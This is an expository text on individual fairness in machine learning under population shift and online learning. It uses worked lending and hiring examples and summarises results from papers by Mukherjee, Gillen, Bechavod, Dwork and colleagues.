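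A fairness bound based on a sample of applicants from one city doesn't cover a second city with a different mix of applicants. Suppose a rule is unfair only in pairs that include a member of one group. If that group makes up 0.1% of applicants in the first city and 20% in the second, such pairs make up 0.2% of all pairs in the first city and 36% in the second.

A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every possible pair of applicants stays fair as applicants change, as long as the metric is still right. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender's approval probability equals the score. Many applicants in the new city are recent immigrants whose scores are low only because their credit histories are short. A panel might judge an immigrant with a score of 0.3 to be at distance 0 from a local borrower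 with a score of 0.6, which would require equal approval probabilities, but the rule still gives them 0.3 and 0.6.

A lender that can justify a limit on how much its applicant pool will shift keeps part of its fairness guarantee. If no kind of applicant becomes more than c times as common, the share of unfair pairs grows by a factor of at most c², because each person in a pair can be up to c times as common. With c = 2, a share of 1% becomes at most 4%. A group that grows from 0.1% to 20% of applicants becomes 200 times as common, which makes the bound useless. A fresh audit would work much better. If the rule is unfair in every pair that includes a member of that group, judges who assess 100 random pairs a day would find about 36 unfair ones on the first day.

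### When fairness helps with a new population

Domain adaptation methods aim to keep a machine learning model accurate when it moves from a source population with recorded outcomes to a target population without them. Mukherjee, Petersen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* that training for individual fairness can help.

Their main assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of people changes but the expected outcome for a given file does not. They also assume that people who are similar under the metric have nearly the same expected outcome. Training minimises the prediction loss on past applicants plus a penalty when similar people, some from each population, get different outputs. The penalty has the same form as the one Petersen and colleagues use for smoothing. For constants C₁ and C₂, they show that

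target error ≤ C₁ · (source error + λ · penalty of the trained rule) + C₂ · penalty of the true relationship,

where error means distance from the expected outcome. The lender needs the new applicants' files but none of their repayment records. It also needs some resemblance between the two populations, because the constants grow as the links between them weaken.

This theorem is about accuracy and applies to fairness only indirectly. If the trained rule is close to the expected outcomes, and those outcomes are nearly equal for similar people, then the rule treats similar people alike on average. The theorem gives little assurance of fairness if a regulator deliberately sets small distances between people who repay at different rates, for instance to offset past discrimination.

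Mukherjee and colleagues also cover a lender with no files from the new population. The lender can train its model with a penalty like SenSeI's, which searches for the similar variant of each applicant that the model treats most differently. The squared error is then at most four times the sum of the source error and the two penalties, in every population that the search could create by moving people a limited average distance. If the source error is 0.01 and each penalty is 0.005, the bound is 0.08, so the typical error could rise from 10 percentage points to as much as 28.

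They tested these methods on the biographies and toxic comments from the SenSeI experiments. To simulate a changed population, they gave more weight to groups that are rare in the training data or that the model serves badly. For occupations, the shifted measure uses the accuracy for whichever gender has the lower accuracy in each occupation. For comments, it is the share of harmless comments that the model classifies as harmless, with each identity group weighted equally.

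| Method | Occupations, balanced accuracy | Occupations, shifted measure | Comments, balanced accuracy | Comments, shifted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 77.9% | 80.7% | 75.0% |
| Graph smoothing | 84.6% | 77.6% | 70.5% | 84.5% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| SenSR | 84.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 77.2% |

SenSeI and SenSR gained two to four points on the shifted measures with little downside. The results for graph smoothing are less convincing. It brought no improvement on occupations, and although it gained a lot on comments, its balanced accuracy there fell by ten points, probably because it flagged fewer comments of any kind.

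Domain adaptation methods can also help enforce individual fairness. These methods often learn a representation that has the same distribution in two populations, and Mukherjee and colleagues treat men and women as the two populations. In their model, an applicant's file is the sum of a part that reflects relevant qualities, a fixed shift for one gender, and noise. If a linear representation has the same distribution for both genders, it must have removed the shift, since otherwise the two averages would differ.

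A lender could therefore use a split of its data instead of a metric. But the proof assumes that the relevant qualities are independent of gender. In practice, the best of three such methods raised consistency by only 1.3 percentage points for occupations and 3.3 for comments, much less than SenSeI did.

### Tuning the rule when the files arrive

The graph method needs the new applicants' files during training, when a lender may not have them. In *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning*, Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024) first train a logistic regression with the fairness penalty on past applicants alone. If the population shifts, they give more weight to past applicants who resemble the new ones. When the new files arrive, they adjust the regression's coefficients to reduce the penalty among the new applicants.

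Estimating those weights takes some files from the new population, so under a real shift the training depends partly on that population. A more serious weakness of the adjustment is that it minimises only the fairness penalty. A rule that gives everybody 0.5 has zero penalty, so the tuning pushes the coefficients towards such a rule, and the predictions stay accurate only if the tuning stops early enough.

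Without a shift, the method performed about as well on the 1,000 customers in the German credit data as the one that uses both sets of files in training. Its AUC was 0.773, against 0.772 for the combined method and 0.778 for ordinary logistic regression. Changing a customer's sex left the prediction the same in 96.3% of cases, up from 94.0% for logistic regression. However, the false negative rate rose from 52% to 74%, so the predictions may be more consistent partly because fewer of them are positive.

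Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues warn that consistency can mislead. They propose measuring the share of pairs with different recorded outcomes that get the same prediction, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised that share by only 1.9 percentage points. This measure is also flawed, because a model that gives two such people the same prediction must be wrong about one of them. In these experiments, it also counted all pairs, however dissimilar.

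To test a real shift, they trained on young customers and applied the rule to old ones, but they did not compare the methods statistically. Larger datasets exceeded their laptop's memory, because the penalty needs a similarity for every pair of people. A large change in who applies, which is the case a lender cares about most, is therefore almost untested.

### Learning from complaints

A lender can also learn the metric while it makes decisions. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who cannot write down the distances between people but "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, k people apply and the lender assigns each a probability of being chosen. An auditor then lists every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between them under the metric, without saying by how much. The lender also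 sees the rewards from the people it chose.

The method guesses the distances between applicants and solves the fairness linear program with those guesses. A complaint about a pair means that the guess for that pair was too large. If there is no complaint, the guess was not too large, provided that the lender treated the pair as differently as the guess allowed. If the lender treated them more alike than that, the lack of a complaint doesn't show whether the guess was too large.

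Suppose the same kind of pair applies every day, the true distance is 0.3, and the lender always wants the widest gap. It could search by halving:

| Day | Guess and gap | Auditor | Excess over the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | complains | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | is silent | none |
| 3 | 0.375 | complains | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | complains | 0.0125 |

The system learns from mistakes that harm the people who apply on the first day. The worse-treated applicant that day gets a chance up to twenty percentage points too low, compared with about one point for the worse-treated applicant on day four.

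With d features, the lender has to learn a whole Mahalanobis matrix, so Gillen and colleagues use a multidimensional version of this search. They prove that the total number of pairs with an excess above ε is at most on the order of

k² · d² · ln(d/ε),

for a matrix of fixed scale. For a fixed ε, this number never grows, however long the lender operates. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the applicants, so a change of population cannot break it. It does require that the metric really is a Mahalanobis metric and stays the same.

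With 10 applicants per round, 20 features and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 240,000 pairs, leaving out constants. A round has only 45 pairs, so the bound would allow a violation on every pair for more than 5,000 rounds.

Regret is how much more the lender would have earned by making the best fair decisions with full knowledge of the metric and the expected rewards. If expected rewards are linear in the d features, regret over T rounds grows roughly as d√T, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of T. The lender can earn at most 1 per round. For d = 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first term averages 0.2 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.02 over a million.

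The fairness condition applies only within a round, so an applicant in the first week may get a much lower chance than an identical one a year later without violating it. Gillen and colleagues argue that a lender should be able to improve without being bound by choices it made before it knew anything about the metric. They add that if the condition applied across rounds, no method could guarantee both that average regret shrinks towards zero and that violations become rare.

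### One complaint per round

Listing every unfair pair is demanding for an auditor. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022, a corrected version of a 2020 paper), the auditor reports only one pair per round, or none if they find no violation beyond a set tolerance. The distances can have any form, need not obey the triangle inequality, and may change from round to round.

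The method turns complaints into invented data. If the auditor objects that Ann's 0.9 is too far above Ben's 0.4, the method adds C records in which Ann defaulted and C in which Ben repaid. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the real and invented records together, which moves the two probabilities closer.

One version chooses among a finite family of N rules. Its regret, measured in extra errors compared with the best rule that is fair in every round, is at most

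(C + k) · √(T · ln N).

The same bound applies to the number of rounds with a violation. C must be at least (k + 1)/ε, where ε is the extra tolerance that the auditor allows the lender beyond what the best rule gets. With k = 10 applicants per round, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rules, C is 110. The bound then exceeds the number of rounds until about 100,000 have passed. It falls to 32% of rounds after a million and 3% after a hundred million.

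The original paper had an error in the proof about violations, and the corrected bound needs an extra assumption, which is that the lender's rules make at least as many errors as the best fair rule in the rounds without a violation. This can fail because the lender's rule only has to be fair to the applicants in that round, while the best fair rule has to be fair in every round. Any accuracy the lender gains in these rounds can offset the penalties for violations in other rounds. Bechavod and colleagues expect the assumption to be roughly right when the rounds resemble one another, for example when large groups come from the same population. The assumption is least secure when applicants are changing.

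If the population stays the same, the lender can eventually stop learning and use the average of all its rules. This average is approximately metric-fair for new applicants whom no auditor will see. Its extra slack and its share of unfair pairs both shrink in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds. This result needs only sparse feedback, whereas Rothblum and Yona's guarantee requires known distances.

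Early applicants don't get this protection, because a complaint changes the rule for the next round but not the decision that prompted it. A lender could reopen such decisions itself, but neither algorithm includes that step.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

Bechavod and colleagues assume the lender sees everyone's outcome at the end of each round, but a real lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If it wrongly rejects everyone from a new neighbourhood, it won't get the repayment records that would show its mistake.

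Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, deal with this by changing how the algorithm counts errors. Approving someone costs 0 if she repays and 1 if she defaults. Rejecting anyone costs ½, whatever she would have done:

| Applicant | True cost of approving | True cost of rejecting | New cost of approving | New cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
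| Would default | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

In both rows, the difference between approving and rejecting is exactly half the true difference, so any two rules still rank in the same order. The lender can calculate the new costs of its own decisions without seeing any hidden outcome. It still has to approve some people who look like poor risks, because it can only learn whether people repay by approving them. Some early applicants will therefore get loans they cannot repay.

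Bechavod and Roth also replace the single auditor with a panel that may change every round. A gap counts as a violation if at least a chosen share of the panel objects. Suppose five auditors would put Ann and Ben at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. If three objections are enough, the panel acts exactly like the auditor with 0.3, and the gap of 0.5 between Ann and Ben is a violation. If one objection is enough, the strictest auditor decides. The deciding auditor can differ from pair to pair. The lender can vary the required share without asking the auditors anything new.

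Their analysis combines the two goals in one inequality. C · ε times the number of rounds with violations, plus the regret in errors, is at most the algorithm's regret on the combined objective. The lender can make at most k fewer errors per round than the best fair rule, so the share of rounds with violations is at most k/(C · ε) plus a term that depends on how fast the algorithm learns. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and C = 10,000, the first term is 1%. A heavy penalty can limit violations without an assumption about the quiet rounds, but the lender makes more errors while the algorithm learns.

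### Fair steps, unfair process

Fairness within each round does not guarantee that identical people are treated alike when they apply in different rounds and face different competitors. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study processes in which an organisation first selects a group, called a cohort, and then scores its members. For example, an employer might hire a team and later promote one person from it. Even if both steps are fair, the whole process can be arbitrarily unfair.

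Suppose an employer has one place and four candidates. Leo scores 0.1, Jane and Kim both score 0.5, and Mia scores 0.9. The distance between two candidates is the difference in their scores, so Jane and Kim are at distance 0. The employer shortlists either Jane and Leo or Kim and Mia, each pair with probability ½. It then picks one of the two at random, giving the stronger candidate a chance exactly 0.4 higher than the weaker one's, which equals the distance between them.

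| Candidate | Chance of being shortlisted | Chance once on the shortlist | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Leo | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Kim | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Mia | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

An auditor who checks each stage separately finds that everybody has an equal chance of being shortlisted, and that the gap between candidates' chances of being chosen from each shortlist equals the distance between them. Yet overall, Jane is more than twice as likely as Kim to get the place.

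An employer may disadvantage minority employees even when it means well. Dwork and colleagues describe one company that always gives minority employees a mentor on their team, and another that maliciously pairs them with stronger colleagues. In both, minority employees lose promotions to these teammates.

An auditor could test the whole process at once, but the employer would then need another audit whenever it changed its promotion policy. Dwork and colleagues propose designing the selection so that it stays fair under many later policies. The people who run the later stage only have to commit to a limit on how much the other members of a candidate's cohort can affect the candidate's outcome. Under one such limit, if a similar person takes someone's place in a cohort, their scores may differ by at most the distance between the two people.

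Under that limit, a monotonic selection is enough. If Kim is at least as likely as Jane to be selected, monotonic means that every cohort with Kim is at least as likely as the same cohort with Jane in her place. The employer in the example could draw two of the four candidates at random, so that all six possible shortlists are equally likely, and leave the final step as it is. Jane and Kim then each have an overall chance of 0.25, Leo has about 0.12 and Mia about 0.38. The gap between any two candidates' chances is within the distance between them.

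Overall chances can still hide a difference that matters to the people selected. Suppose Alice and Bob are 0.1 apart and each has a 10% chance of joining a team, but Alice would then have a 90% chance of promotion and Bob 10%. Their overall chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, which passes. Their job offers are nevertheless very different. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define fairness among those selected, and give a stricter procedure for it:

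1. Give each candidate a selection probability, with differences no larger than the distances.
2. Flip a coin with that probability for each candidate.
3. If enough candidates pass, draw the cohort from them at random. Otherwise start again.

These guarantees assume that the employer chooses its scoring rule before seeing the cohort. They do not cover an employer that switches to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would have received the largest one.

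A lender with a fixed weekly budget also has cohorts, but they depend on when people apply, and the lender can't reshuffle them. If it ranks each week's applicants against one another, the same file can be approved in a quiet week and rejected in a busy one. A rule that computes each approval probability from the applicant's own file alone avoids this, but the lender then no longer controls exactly how many loans it makes in a week.
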